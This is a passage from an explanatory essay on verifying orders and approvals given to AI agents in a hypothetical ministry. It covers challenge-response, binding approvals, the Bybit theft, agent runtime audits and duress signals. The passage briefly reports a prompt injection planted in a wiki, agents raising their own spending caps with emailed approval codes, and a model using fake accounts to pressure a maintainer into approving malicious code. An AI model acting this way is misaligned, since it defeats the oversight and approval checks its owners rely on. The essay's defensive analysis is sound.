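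The same rule applies to the legal office's genuine reply, if that also arrives through a tool. Under the Spec, a higher-ranking instruction can give such material authority, so the ministry would have to state in its developer instructions that answers from the legal office have authority. The AI would then depend on the security of that source. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this is odd and ask the user to confirm before acting.

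In the ministry, the fallback would send the question back to the official who wants the search. It works well when an outsider is trying to deceive the user, but it gives no protection when the user is the attacker. The root rules offer some protection, because a user can't switch off their prohibitions on breaking the law. They help less when the AI can't tell whether the search is legal, which is why it asked.

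A role also shows how a message entered the system, not who sent it. Anyone who logs in with the official's password gets the official's role. OpenAI notes that developers can send the model any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. It also says that a model may be unable to tell whether the user and the developer are different people. Someone who controls the ministry's application could therefore give a false instruction the highest rank available to the ministry.

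Models don't always follow the labels either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models tell roles apart by writing style instead of by the tags that mark them, so an instruction that merely sounds official may get more weight than its role allows. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

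OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command and new guidance on how context should inform a model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

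### Checking a claimed identity

A good check requires something that the real minister or legal office can easily produce and an impostor can't. Knowledge of the ministry's affairs isn't enough, because an impostor can get it from leaked documents or former staff. A video call isn't enough either, since fraudsters deceived an Arup employee on one by using deepfakes of colleagues.

The simplest check is to call back. When a message arrives in the minister's name, the AI calls the minister's office on a number from a directory the ministry prepared in advance, and asks whether the office sent the message. It ignores any telephone number, link or reply address in the message itself. An impostor who has only copied the minister's name or voice will not receive that call. A company that gets an emergency data request can do the same by calling the police force's published number.

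Calling back fails if the attacker controls the address on file. The two agents' owner would have faced this problem if the story about the stolen accounts had been true, because the address the agents already held and used was the one in doubt. The directory should therefore list at least two routes that don't depend on the same account. It also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can choose which contacts the AI accepts as genuine.

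Challenge and response is a stronger check, because it tests whether the other side holds a secret key. It builds on the digital signature and goes as follows:

1. The ministry's software generates a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the legal office with the AI's question.
2. The office decides, and its signing device signs the challenge, the question and the answer together.
3. The software checks the signature with the office's public key, which it has held since before the question arose.
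4. It checks that the signed challenge is the one it has just sent, and then never accepts that challenge again.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. With a 128-bit number, the chance that a recorded response matches a new challenge is one in 2¹²⁸. Signing the question and answer together with the number ties the reply to this one order.

Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, work on this principle. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the device signs the website's challenge along with the address of the site requesting the signature. Someone who has watched earlier logins can't produce a new one, and a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one. In the ministry, ordinary software should do these checks and keep the location database locked until they pass. If the language model did the checking, an attacker might get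 it to accept an invalid signature, just as Abbas and Xu's answers got three models to accept that the user was a developer.

The key should be issued to the office rather than to the current chief legal officer, who might otherwise still be able to approve searches after moving to another job. The ministry can attach the office's powers to the key, so that the legal office's key is valid for surveillance questions and the procurement team's is not. The software then applies the Austrian rule about orders from an office without authority. When the chief legal officer leaves, the successor takes over the signing device and the ministry withdraws the predecessor's access to it.

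An office key doesn't show which lawyer used it. The office could require each lawyer to sign with a personal key first, and use the office's key only on answers that carry such a signature. The AI would then see one stable identity, and investigators could still find out who decided. This assumes that the list of valid keys can be trusted, because a minister who can add a loyal aide's key to it doesn't need to impersonate anyone.

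An out-of-band check verifies a message over a separate channel that its sender does not control. Two channels are not enough if the attacker can reach both. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a password and a one-time code typed into the same fake website, which amount to a single safeguard against the person who runs the site. They add that a key stored on an AI agent's own computer gives no independent protection once an attacker has taken over the agent.

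Confirming a claim through a second channel is harder in government because the ministry's email, telephone directory and login system may all have the same administrators, who answer to the minister. A call from the AI to the legal office would then be out of band for a foreign hacker but possibly not for the minister's own staff. To guard against insiders, the second channel has to be outside the ministry's control. If the official says that a judge has issued a warrant, the AI could check with the court's registry through a connection that the court runs.

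Software can make these checks with little effort, but people take longer because an answer may have to wait until somebody at the office is awake. An impostor can exploit the delay by claiming that lives depend on an immediate search. A duty lawyer who can answer at any hour would weaken this excuse for skipping the check. The ministry would also do well not to treat urgency as evidence of rank, since a genuine minister and an impostor can both be in a hurry.

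### When the order is genuine

US nuclear launch orders go through some of the most careful authentication anywhere. To order a launch, the president must first answer a challenge from a military command centre, using codes on a card that the president carries. The order sent to the missile crews contains further codes, which the crews compare with sealed ones in a locked safe. These steps make it very hard for an impostor to start a nuclear war. They establish that the order came from the president through the proper channel, but not whether the president had a lawful reason to give it.

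In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Matching codes could not establish this. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know, removed him from the training and later discharged him.

The Air Force has a serious argument, since nuclear deterrence depends on a response within minutes, and an enemy might risk an attack if it expected missile crews to stop and debate their orders. But that argument applies to very few of the orders a government will give to AI systems. For example, the search for the protest organisers can wait a day while somebody reads the warrant.

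In an older case, authentication helped the wrong side. On 20 July 1944 German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb. The conspirators in Berlin told army units that he was dead and used an emergency plan to try to take over the government. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in the city, followed their orders and sealed off the government quarter. He then went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who telephoned Hitler and handed Remer the receiver. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and obeyed his order to crush the revolt.

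The call worked as an out-of-band check should. It went over a line that the conspirators had failed to cut, and it exposed the false report on which their orders depended. But it also returned the battalion to the command of Hitler, who was directing a genocide, and Remer could not have learned from it whether the orders were lawful.

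## Forged, reused and misdescribed approvals

A genuine approval from the legal office can still be attached to the wrong act. Even if the ministry's location database opens only with the office's digital signature, someone could reuse an earlier approval or get a lawyer to sign by describing the search falsely.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how AI agents ask for approval and found that an approval can fail in what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer's device signs, or what the system then executes. For example, a court might issue a warrant for 40 suspects when an official wants the location histories of all 400 protest organisers. The office's signature would be genuine if a lawyer read a request about the 40 while the signing device received one about the 400. It would also be genuine if the lawyer read and signed the request about the 40 and somebody lengthened the list before the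 AI ran the search.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that released money only after three authorised people signed. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Thieves took about 1.46 billion US dollars. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

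The signatures in the Bybit theft were genuine. Bybit managed its approvals through Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application, which the thieves altered after breaking into a developer's computer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the application worked normally until Bybit's signers came to approve a transfer from the targeted wallet. The signers then saw the transfer they expected, but their signing devices received a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports the same account from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

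A signing device can have its own screen, so that its owner need not trust the computer it is connected to. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers might have seen on their devices, and the decisive part was a string of code that a person can't read. Some devices can't display such a request at all, so their owners have to sign without seeing it. One field did show that the transaction was not an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type that January, so even a careful signer might have let it pass.

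Requiring three signatures helps most when the signers make mistakes independently. If each had a 1 per cent chance of missing a bad request, all three would miss it about once in a million times. At Bybit, the signers all relied on the same application, so one break-in deceived all of them, and a fourth signer using it would have added little protection.

Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that show requests in readable form, and a simpler wallet without the function that the thieves exploited. They also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. The ministry could use such a service to block any search for a person not named in the warrant, even if a lawyer had approved the search by mistake.

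### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law tries to prevent this kind of mismatch through dynamic linking, which ties a customer's approval to one particular payment. The European Commission's rules of 2018 set four conditions in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*:

- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
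- The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering at every stage. A plain one-time code would not meet these conditions because nothing in it identifies the payment, so a thief who obtained the code could use it to approve a different payment.

The rule is looser for batches of payments. The code must match the total amount and the payees, so as the rule is worded, somebody could move money between payees without invalidating the code. Similarly, the signature on an approval for "40 persons" has to cover their names and not just the number, because otherwise an official could replace all 40.

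The EU is replacing its payment rules. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected the new rules to apply from the first half of 2028. The firm assumed the rules would be published by early summer 2026, so they will probably apply later.

### The ministry's order, signed and altered

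To link its own approvals in this way, the ministry first has to write each order down as a fixed set of fields.

| Field | Order the lawyer approved | Order after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Compile location histories for 1 to 7 March | Unchanged |
| Persons | 40 people, by name and identity number | 400 people, by name and identity number |
| Legal basis | Warrant 118 of the district court | Unchanged |
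| Issuing office | Department of Public Order | Unchanged |
| Expiry | 10 March, 18:00 | Unchanged |
| One-time number | A random 128-bit number | Unchanged |

The ministry's software hashes all six fields together, and the legal office's device signs the hash. Before the database releases anything, its own software hashes the order it is about to execute and checks the signature against that hash.

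RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how the check works. In a toy version, the office's public key is the pair 3233 and 17, and its secret key is 2753. Suppose the order for 40 people has the hash 2790.

1. To sign, the office's device raises the hash to the power of the secret key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3233. Since 2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65, the signature is 65.
2. To check, the database's software raises the signature to the power of 17. The result, 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790, equals the order's hash, so the signature is valid.
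3. Somebody now replaces the 40 names with 400, and the order's hash becomes, say, 1314. The signature still yields 2790. The two numbers differ, the check fails, and the database stays closed.

To pass the check, a forger would need a signature that yields 1314. Computing one requires the secret key, which anyone can work out after factoring 3233 into the primes 61 and 53. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor. Real systems also use much longer hashes, so that a forger can't just try altered orders until one has the right hash.

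The fields need clear boundaries too. If the software ran the number of persons and the warrant number together, 40 persons under warrant 0118 and 400 persons under warrant 118 would both become 400118. The two orders would have the same hash, so a signature on one would be valid for the other. Kodathala and colleagues call this class of attack challenge ambiguity. They prevent it by labelling every field in a standard format, which also keeps harmless differences, such as field order, from changing the hash.

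The one-time number prevents reuse, as it does in challenge and response, and the expiry time prevents late use.

In 2026, attackers used old approvals to steal about 280 million dollars from the cryptocurrency trading platform Drift. Any two members of Drift's five-person security council could approve an action, and the attackers tricked two of them into signing transactions that gave away control of the platform. The attackers executed these transactions weeks later, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that transactions on the Solana blockchain normally expire after roughly 90 seconds, but that these used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

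A short expiry time also helps when nobody is cheating. The court may withdraw the warrant, or the police may clear one of the 40 suspects, and an approval from last month would not reflect that change.

### When an approval is a real second check

A website that asks for a password and a code from a phone relies on two factors, and stealing one should not help a thief get the other. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same test to approvals for AI agents. An approval is a real second factor only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action the system executes.

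Agents can already produce some approvals themselves. Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* that researchers found agents using emailed approval codes to raise their own cryptocurrency spending caps. An agent with access to such a code can raise its cap without its owner's consent.

Kodathala and colleagues break the test down into seven properties:

1. Independence: nothing under the agent's control can read, forge or answer the approval.
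2. Binding: the system executes only the action that the reviewer's signature covers.
3. Single use: the approval expires, and it works once.
4. Trusted display: software outside the agent's control writes what the reviewer sees, and two different actions never look the same. The agent may add an explanation, but only in an area marked as untrusted.
5. Outside proof: anybody with the reviewer's public key can check what the reviewer's device signed.
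6. Limited scope: a standing approval, such as "allow similar requests", covers only what the reviewer chose to leave open, within fixed limits.
7. Flood resistance: the agent can't get its way by asking again and again.

Bybit's approvals had the second property, since the blockchain executed exactly what the three devices had signed, but they lacked the fourth. Outside proof did not help either, because the signatures proved that the signers' devices had approved the theft.

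### How existing agent software handles approvals

The same researchers examined ten agent runtimes, the software for building and running agents. They tested nine and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. The others did poorly where the researchers could measure them.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the runtime execute only the approved action? | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
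| Does an approval work only once? | 2 passed, 5 passed in part |
| Does the runtime limit approval requests? | All 7 failed |

LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI failed on binding because other software could change the details of an action after a person approved it. The OpenAI Agents SDK was among those that passed, since it rejects a resumed task whose details have changed. Five runtimes recorded used approvals only in the task's saved state, so the same approval worked again after somebody restored an earlier state. As far as Kodathala and colleagues could tell from the runtimes' interfaces, none of the ten produces a signed record that an outsider could check.

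These results are for default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The audit also did not cover three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Still, a ministry that only switched on a runtime's approval step would probably get much less protection than it expected.

Google's payment protocol for agents rejected every attack on binding that researchers ran against it. They found that an approval protocol from Microsoft was the strongest design they tested, apart from their own. Binding therefore seems to depend mostly on developers using known methods. Displays are harder to secure. Most attacks that worked against real designs exploited what the reviewer sees, through padding, label spoofing, or screens that look identical for two different actions.

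### A design with a proof

As a point of comparison, Kodathala and colleagues built their own approval system, called Agent Step-Up. In the ministry it would work like this:

1. The AI sends its request to a gateway, a separate computer that the AI can't control.
2. The gateway puts the request into a standard form and hashes it. Fixed rules determine whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a reviewer. If a reviewer has to decide, the gateway stores the request.
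3. The lawyer opens a page on a phone. The gateway fills in the page from the stored request and puts the AI's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the lawyer agrees, the phone uses a passkey to sign the hash together with an identifier for this approval and a one-time number.
5. The gateway checks the signature and executes the stored request once. If the AI has meanwhile sent a version with more names, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

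They then analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. The analysis covers any number of sessions and assumes a hostile agent that chooses every request and sees every reply. The researchers stated 53 properties, some for their own design and some for weaker ones, and the results matched their expectations for all of them. For example, Tamarin proved that one approval leads to at most one execution, and it found the expected attacks on the weaker designs.

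The proof that the gateway executes only what the reviewer approved depends on three assumptions:

- The reviewer decides from the gateway's description, not from the agent's explanation.
- Nobody but the reviewer can register the reviewer's first key.
- The page shows the same request that the phone signs.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Bybit's application violated the assumption about the page. Passkeys don't display what they sign, so somebody who took over the gateway's page could show the lawyer 40 names and obtain a signature for 400. The AI could not do this in the researchers' design, but an administrator of the gateway might. Someone outside the ministry should therefore run the gateway, or at least the page where lawyers sign.

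A proof of this kind also applies to a simplified model, not to the gateway's 5,600 lines of code, and it cannot show whether a busy lawyer reads the page.

### What the experiments measured

Kodathala and colleagues simulated human reviewers with simple programs, some of which missed attacks at rates the researchers had assumed, and also used language models as automated reviewers. No human subjects took part. The results are useful for comparing designs, but a ministry can't use them to estimate how often its lawyers would catch an attack.

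Binding each approval to the details of an action made the clearest difference. Attacks that swapped the action after approval or reused the approval succeeded every time without binding and never against Agent Step-Up. Attempts to extend a standing approval to a new recipient also failed against Agent Step-Up when the simulated reviewer was fairly attentive. A careless reviewer did worse with standing approvals than without them, because one hasty decision also let later requests through. The ministry would do better not to allow standing approvals for searches of people's location histories.

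Binding doesn't help if the reviewer approves the wrong action. The researchers tested this on 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted attack from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. The agent described the user's task while requesting something else. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the reviewer sees | Reviewer who compares the display with the task | Reviewer who believes the agent |
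|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| The gateway's full description, plus the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The gateway's full description alone | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The gateway's description cut the success rate of forged narration from 0.54 to 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who compared it with the agent's explanation. The remaining successes were actions that the rules allowed without anyone's approval. The simulated reviewer compares more carefully than any person would, so 0.03 is a best case. The gateway's description did not help a reviewer who trusted the agent when the agent's explanation was also shown.

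In the ministry, the explanation would be hard to leave out, because a lawyer can't judge a search without knowing why somebody wants it, and the reasons come from the people who want it. The gateway's description could also be accurate and still be uninformative. A list of 400 identity numbers matches the order exactly, but it doesn't show that these people organised a protest. The lawyer needs facts from a source the official doesn't control, such as a copy of the warrant sent directly by the court.

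Language models also caught more attacks with the gateway's description. Fifteen models from nine companies judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's description. One attack added a hidden recipient to an email that the user had asked the agent to send. All 15 models approved it based on the agent's description but refused it when they saw the full list of recipients.

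The models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless near misses, requests that look a little suspicious but match what the user wanted. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models cited placeholders that the researchers had put where a real email or file would have had text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. There were few test cases, and an attacker who could keep rewording a request might succeed more often than these fixed examples did. Microsoft's protocol doesn't let a language model's verdict count as a human approval. A ministry has a further reason for that rule, because the law gives the power to decide to the reviewing office, not to its software.

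### Flooding and splitting

An agent can also keep sending requests until the reviewer approves one. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad request with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent bad requests is approved is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, that is 49 per cent for three requests and 99.9 per cent for 30.

In the experiments of Kodathala and colleagues, flooding succeeded every time when nothing limited the requests. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, yet flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Such limits reduce the number of requests, but the reviewer is still as likely to err on each one. If the legal office has refused a search and a similar request arrives the next day, the gateway should show the lawyer the earlier refusal, so that the lawyer has some warning that this is another attempt.

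Asking about every action does not solve the problem either. In a simulation of reviewers who tire as requests pile up, asking about every action let through 35% of the attacks, while asking only about large amounts and new payees let through 31%. The difference depends on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire, but it makes sense for a ministry to save its lawyers' attention for the orders that matter.

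The opposite method, which the researchers call threshold splitting, avoids review by keeping each request small. When the rules didn't limit the total, payments too small to need approval added up to a large one every time. Limiting the total stopped this completely. A rule that sends only searches of more than 50 people to the legal office would fail in the same way if the official requested the 400 histories in small groups, so the software has to count people across requests.

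Showing the gateway's description on a separate phone gave no measurable advantage over showing it on the agent's own computer. But the experiments did not include attacks that tampered with that computer's screen, which is when a phone should help. The phone also produces a signature that a court can check later.

### How long a signature can be trusted

The database has to check an approval within hours, but a court may have to check it ten years later. If somebody has broken the signature method by then, anyone could forge a backdated approval. A lawyer who did approve an unlawful search could also claim the signature was forged.

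In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes HAWK as significantly weakened, though no system in use was affected. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the attack is easy to verify because, on a weaker version of HAWK, it recovers secret keys within hours and signs any chosen message. An attacker who recovered the legal office's key could sign an approval for the list of 400, and the binding check would pass.

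In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, so a ministry can't tell from the statement whether its own signatures are affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

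The replacements are the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by factoring the numbers behind it, and could break the other common signature methods in a similar way. Post-quantum methods rely on different mathematical problems. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards.

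On 2 December the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants them to be able to replace one algorithm with another quickly. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports its warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. For the ministry, this applies above all to the lawyers' signing devices, because a device that can use only one signature method could suddenly become useless.

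HAWK shows that a method designed for the post-quantum era can still turn out to be weak. The ministry could have each device sign every approval with two methods that rely on different mathematics, and accept the approval only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both methods.

Switching to a new signing method does not protect approvals that lawyers signed with the old one. Before the old method fails, an independent body can check those approvals, then date and re-sign them with the new method. A court could then still tell that an approval existed before anyone could forge it.

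## Coercing the reviewer

Someone who can frighten or pay the lawyer doesn't need to forge or alter anything. The lawyer approves the search for all 400 names on her own device, and her signature passes every check.

A lawyer's ability to prove what she signed can even help someone threatening her, because that person can use the proof to check whether she obeyed.

### Threats, careers, bribes and crowds

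On 19 December 2004 armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, both keyholders for the vault. They held relatives of both men hostage and sent the officials to work the next day, where the two loaded £26.5 million into the gang's van. Requiring a second keyholder protects a bank if one employee is dishonest or frightened, but this gang coerced both at once.

The gang had prepared for resistance. It knew that one official had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget the advice, according to the prosecution's account in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*. At the time, the prosecution was trying the other official for taking part in the robbery. It later accepted that the rota change at the centre of its case was a chance decision by management and offered no evidence, and the judge acquitted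 him.

Coercion of this sort is violent but short, and the victim wants rescue. A superior's power over a career, by contrast, lasts as long as the job does and leaves no crime to report. The minister's staff may never threaten the lawyer, because she already knows who decides on her next posting. She may also come to believe the arguments she finds for approving, and then she no longer feels coerced.

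Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise undue pressure. They also recommend procedures for reporting it, secure channels for whistleblowers and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest. These measures help a lawyer who wants to resist, but one who has taken a bribe doesn't want help and will keep quiet, and one who fears for her career may doubt that the channel is secure.

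Pressure can also come from invented people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an AI model under test at the institute in July 2026 used fake accounts to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. A legal office could face similar pressure if dozens of apparent colleagues or citizens wrote in to support a search. Because one sender can produce all of those messages, their number is poor evidence, and the office should give weight only to people whose identity it has checked and to reasons it can test.

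### Coercion resistance in elections

Researchers on electronic voting have studied coercion closely because people who vote from home don't have the privacy of a polling booth. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, consider a coercer who can order people to vote a certain way, to abstain, or to hand over their secret keys. They call a voting system coercion-resistant if the coercer can't feasibly determine whether a voter has complied. Threats are then much less effective, since the coercer doesn't know whom to punish.

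Earlier voting systems aimed at a weaker property, receipt-freeness, under which voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. This doesn't stop a coercer from ordering people to stay at home and checking who has voted, or from taking a voter's key and voting in her place. A coercer could similarly order a lawyer to approve, stay away from the review, or surrender her signing device.

Juels and colleagues answer these demands with fake credentials:

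1. At registration, each voter privately receives a secret credential. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy next to the voter's name.
2. To vote, she posts her encrypted choice together with her encrypted credential, through a channel that hides who she is.
3. If somebody demands her credential, she makes up a false one. The coercer can't tell it from a real one and can even vote with it.
4. The officials who count the votes shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the published list, without learning whose they are. They discard every ballot with a false credential.
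5. At some other moment, the voter casts her real vote with her real credential.

The formal definition is a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter obeys, by handing over her real key and not voting, or hands over a false key and votes as she likes. The coercer then guesses which happened. The researchers compare this coercer with one in an ideal election who learns nothing except the final result. The system passes if

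|Pr(correct guess in the real election) − Pr(correct guess from the result alone)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the security parameter k, roughly the length of the keys, grows.

Under this definition, the coercer may still learn from the result whether a voter obeyed him. If he has told one person to abstain and knows that all 100 others will vote, a total of 101 shows that she voted. Coercion resistance therefore depends on the coercer being unsure how everyone else will behave. It also requires private registration and some time when the coercer isn't watching the voter. The work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, which limits the scheme to small elections.

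Coercion is harder to prevent in the ministry's case than in an election. Only one lawyer signs the order, so her decision can't be concealed among other people's, and the coercer can see whether he gets the location histories. A private room for signing, like a polling booth, would stop him from watching her, but it wouldn't hide the outcome.

A panel can give a threatened reviewer some cover. Suppose that three of five lawyers must approve, that a coercer has threatened one of them, and that each of the other four would approve this search with probability 0.2. The panel refuses 82 per cent of the time if she obeys him and 97 per cent of the time if she defies him. A refusal multiplies his odds that she defied him by only about 1.2, so she can plausibly blame her colleagues. This works only if the panel announces its decision without the count, because a count of zero approvals would expose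 her. It also works less well if he has threatened three lawyers, since he might punish all three after a refusal.

*Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting* (2015) describes another method, which lets a voter who voted under pressure overwrite that vote later. This helps only if the coercer can't find out. For the legal office, the equivalent would be a right to withdraw an approval quietly before the database acts on it, so there has to be a delay between the approval and the action.

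### Signalling duress

A duress signal is a covert sign that a person is acting under threat. In the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive, which sent agents into occupied Europe, gave its radio operators secret checks to put in their messages, such as deliberate errors. A message without the checks meant the operator was a prisoner or an impostor. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers in the Netherlands and made him transmit. He left out his checks, but London accepted the messages and kept sending agents. The Germans captured 54 of them, and only four survived.

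In France the next year, SOE did notice that a message in the name of Gilbert Norman lacked its check. It mistook this warning for an oversight and replied by telling him off for forgetting. The Germans holding Norman learned from the reply that there was a check, and soon pressured him into revealing it.

Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, analyse the modern version, a password that looks normal but warns the system. They separate the system's hidden reaction, such as a silent alarm, from its visible response, such as opening the door. The coercer sees only the response, which must not reveal whether the victim typed the panic password. They assume that he knows how the scheme works, can see what the victim types, can make her log in repeatedly, and can choose at random among the passwords she gives him.

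The common scheme has two passwords, one for normal use and one for panic. Whether it works depends on what the coercer wants. A burglar who fears a silent alarm gains nothing by making his victim enter both, since one of them will raise it. The best he can do is pick one at random, which succeeds half the time. A robber at a cash machine may not care about the alarm if he can leave before the police arrive. If the panic password makes the machine dispense marked banknotes, he can make his victim use both passwords and sort the money later.

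Someone who wants the location histories is more like the robber, because he needs only one real approval. He may not fear the alarm if the people who answer it work for him.

To guard against repeated attempts, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account for longer than the coercer can stay if anyone enters two different passwords within a set period. The lock has to trigger whichever password is entered first. If only the panic password triggered it, the coercer could threaten to punish his victim if the account locked, and she would have to use the real one. The coercer can still identify the panic password if he knows that she has recently logged in normally, because a lock then shows that the password he saw was a different one.

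The lock does not help against an employer or a relative who can wait. Against them, the paper suggests a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words acting as a panic password. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 2⁷³ combinations, too many for a coercer to try. A typing error will often produce a non-word, which is rejected in the ordinary way. The scheme also makes bribery riskier, because a buyer can't tell whether the seller is using the real password.

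All these schemes need a safe way to set and reset passwords, or the coercer can demand a new one. They also assume that the server's operator is honest. Clark and Hengartner did not test the schemes on people and called for user studies, so the paper does not show how many frightened people would remember what to type.

### What the AI should do with the signal

The ministry's AI should treat an approval that carries a duress signal as invalid. The location histories can't be recalled once they are released, so a silent alarm sent afterward would come too late for the 400 people on the list. Returning invented histories would be worse than refusing, since they could lead the police to people with no connection to the protest.

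The gateway, the separate computer that checks approvals, is the best place to recognise the signal. The language model need not know about it. If the official asks what has happened, the model can then truthfully answer that the request is pending, and no clever questioning can extract a secret it doesn't have. On receiving a signal, the gateway would:

- show the same acknowledgement as for any other approval;
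- alert people outside the ministry, who can check in person that the lawyer and her family are safe;
- keep the order closed, even if she sends a normal approval a minute later, until those people confirm that she is free.

The gateway must not ask her whether she meant it, since the coercer may be reading the reply, as the Germans were with Norman.

The ordinary acknowledgement can give the lawyer time, but the coercer will eventually notice that the search has not run. Auditors could give her some cover by randomly holding honest approvals for closer review. But if they held 5 per cent of them, a hold would still multiply the coercer's odds that she had signalled by 20, because a signal always causes a hold. To reduce that factor to two, they would have to delay half of all lawful searches. Getting help to her quickly is therefore more important than making the delay look innocent.

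A serious objection to this rule is that a hostage may die because the AI did not give way. A bank can decide that a life is worth more than money and hand over the money, but the ministry would be trading the hostage's safety against that of 400 people who have no say. The AI also can't judge whether the threat is real. A firm rule may deter coercion, because there is little point in threatening a lawyer whose forced approval won't work. But a coercer who hasn't heard of the rule, or doesn't believe it, may still hurt someone. The ministry should explain this risk to its lawyers before they take the job, and it owes them physical protection.

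False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a lawyer sends the signal by mistake once in 1,000 approvals and is actually coerced once in 10,000. About ten of every eleven alarms would be false, and the people who answer them would be tempted to assume, as SOE did, that somebody had forgotten the rules. A short check by someone who knows the lawyer would make it easier to take every alarm seriously.

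A duress signal is less useful against career pressure. The police can't protect a lawyer from a bad appraisal, and if she signals every time she feels pressure, her superior will notice that her approvals never take effect. She needs colleagues who can refuse along with her and a superior who can't punish her for refusing.

### Requiring several approvals

Under threshold approval, at least k of n reviewers must approve an order. If an attacker can corrupt each reviewer independently with probability p, the chance of a corrupt approval is the chance of corrupting k or more:

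P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers out of n. With five reviewers, three required approvals and p = 0.1, the probability of a corrupt approval is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single reviewer.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one superior can coerce all five reviewers, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.028, or about 2.8 per cent. The superior, who mattered little when there was one reviewer, now accounts for most of the risk.

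Requiring more approvals also makes it easier to block lawful orders, because fewer reviewers have to withhold approval. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding approval because of threats, bribes or absence.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Corrupt approval if reviewers are independent | Corrupt approval if a superior may bend all five | Lawful order blocked |
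|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 42% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 10% | 0.05% |
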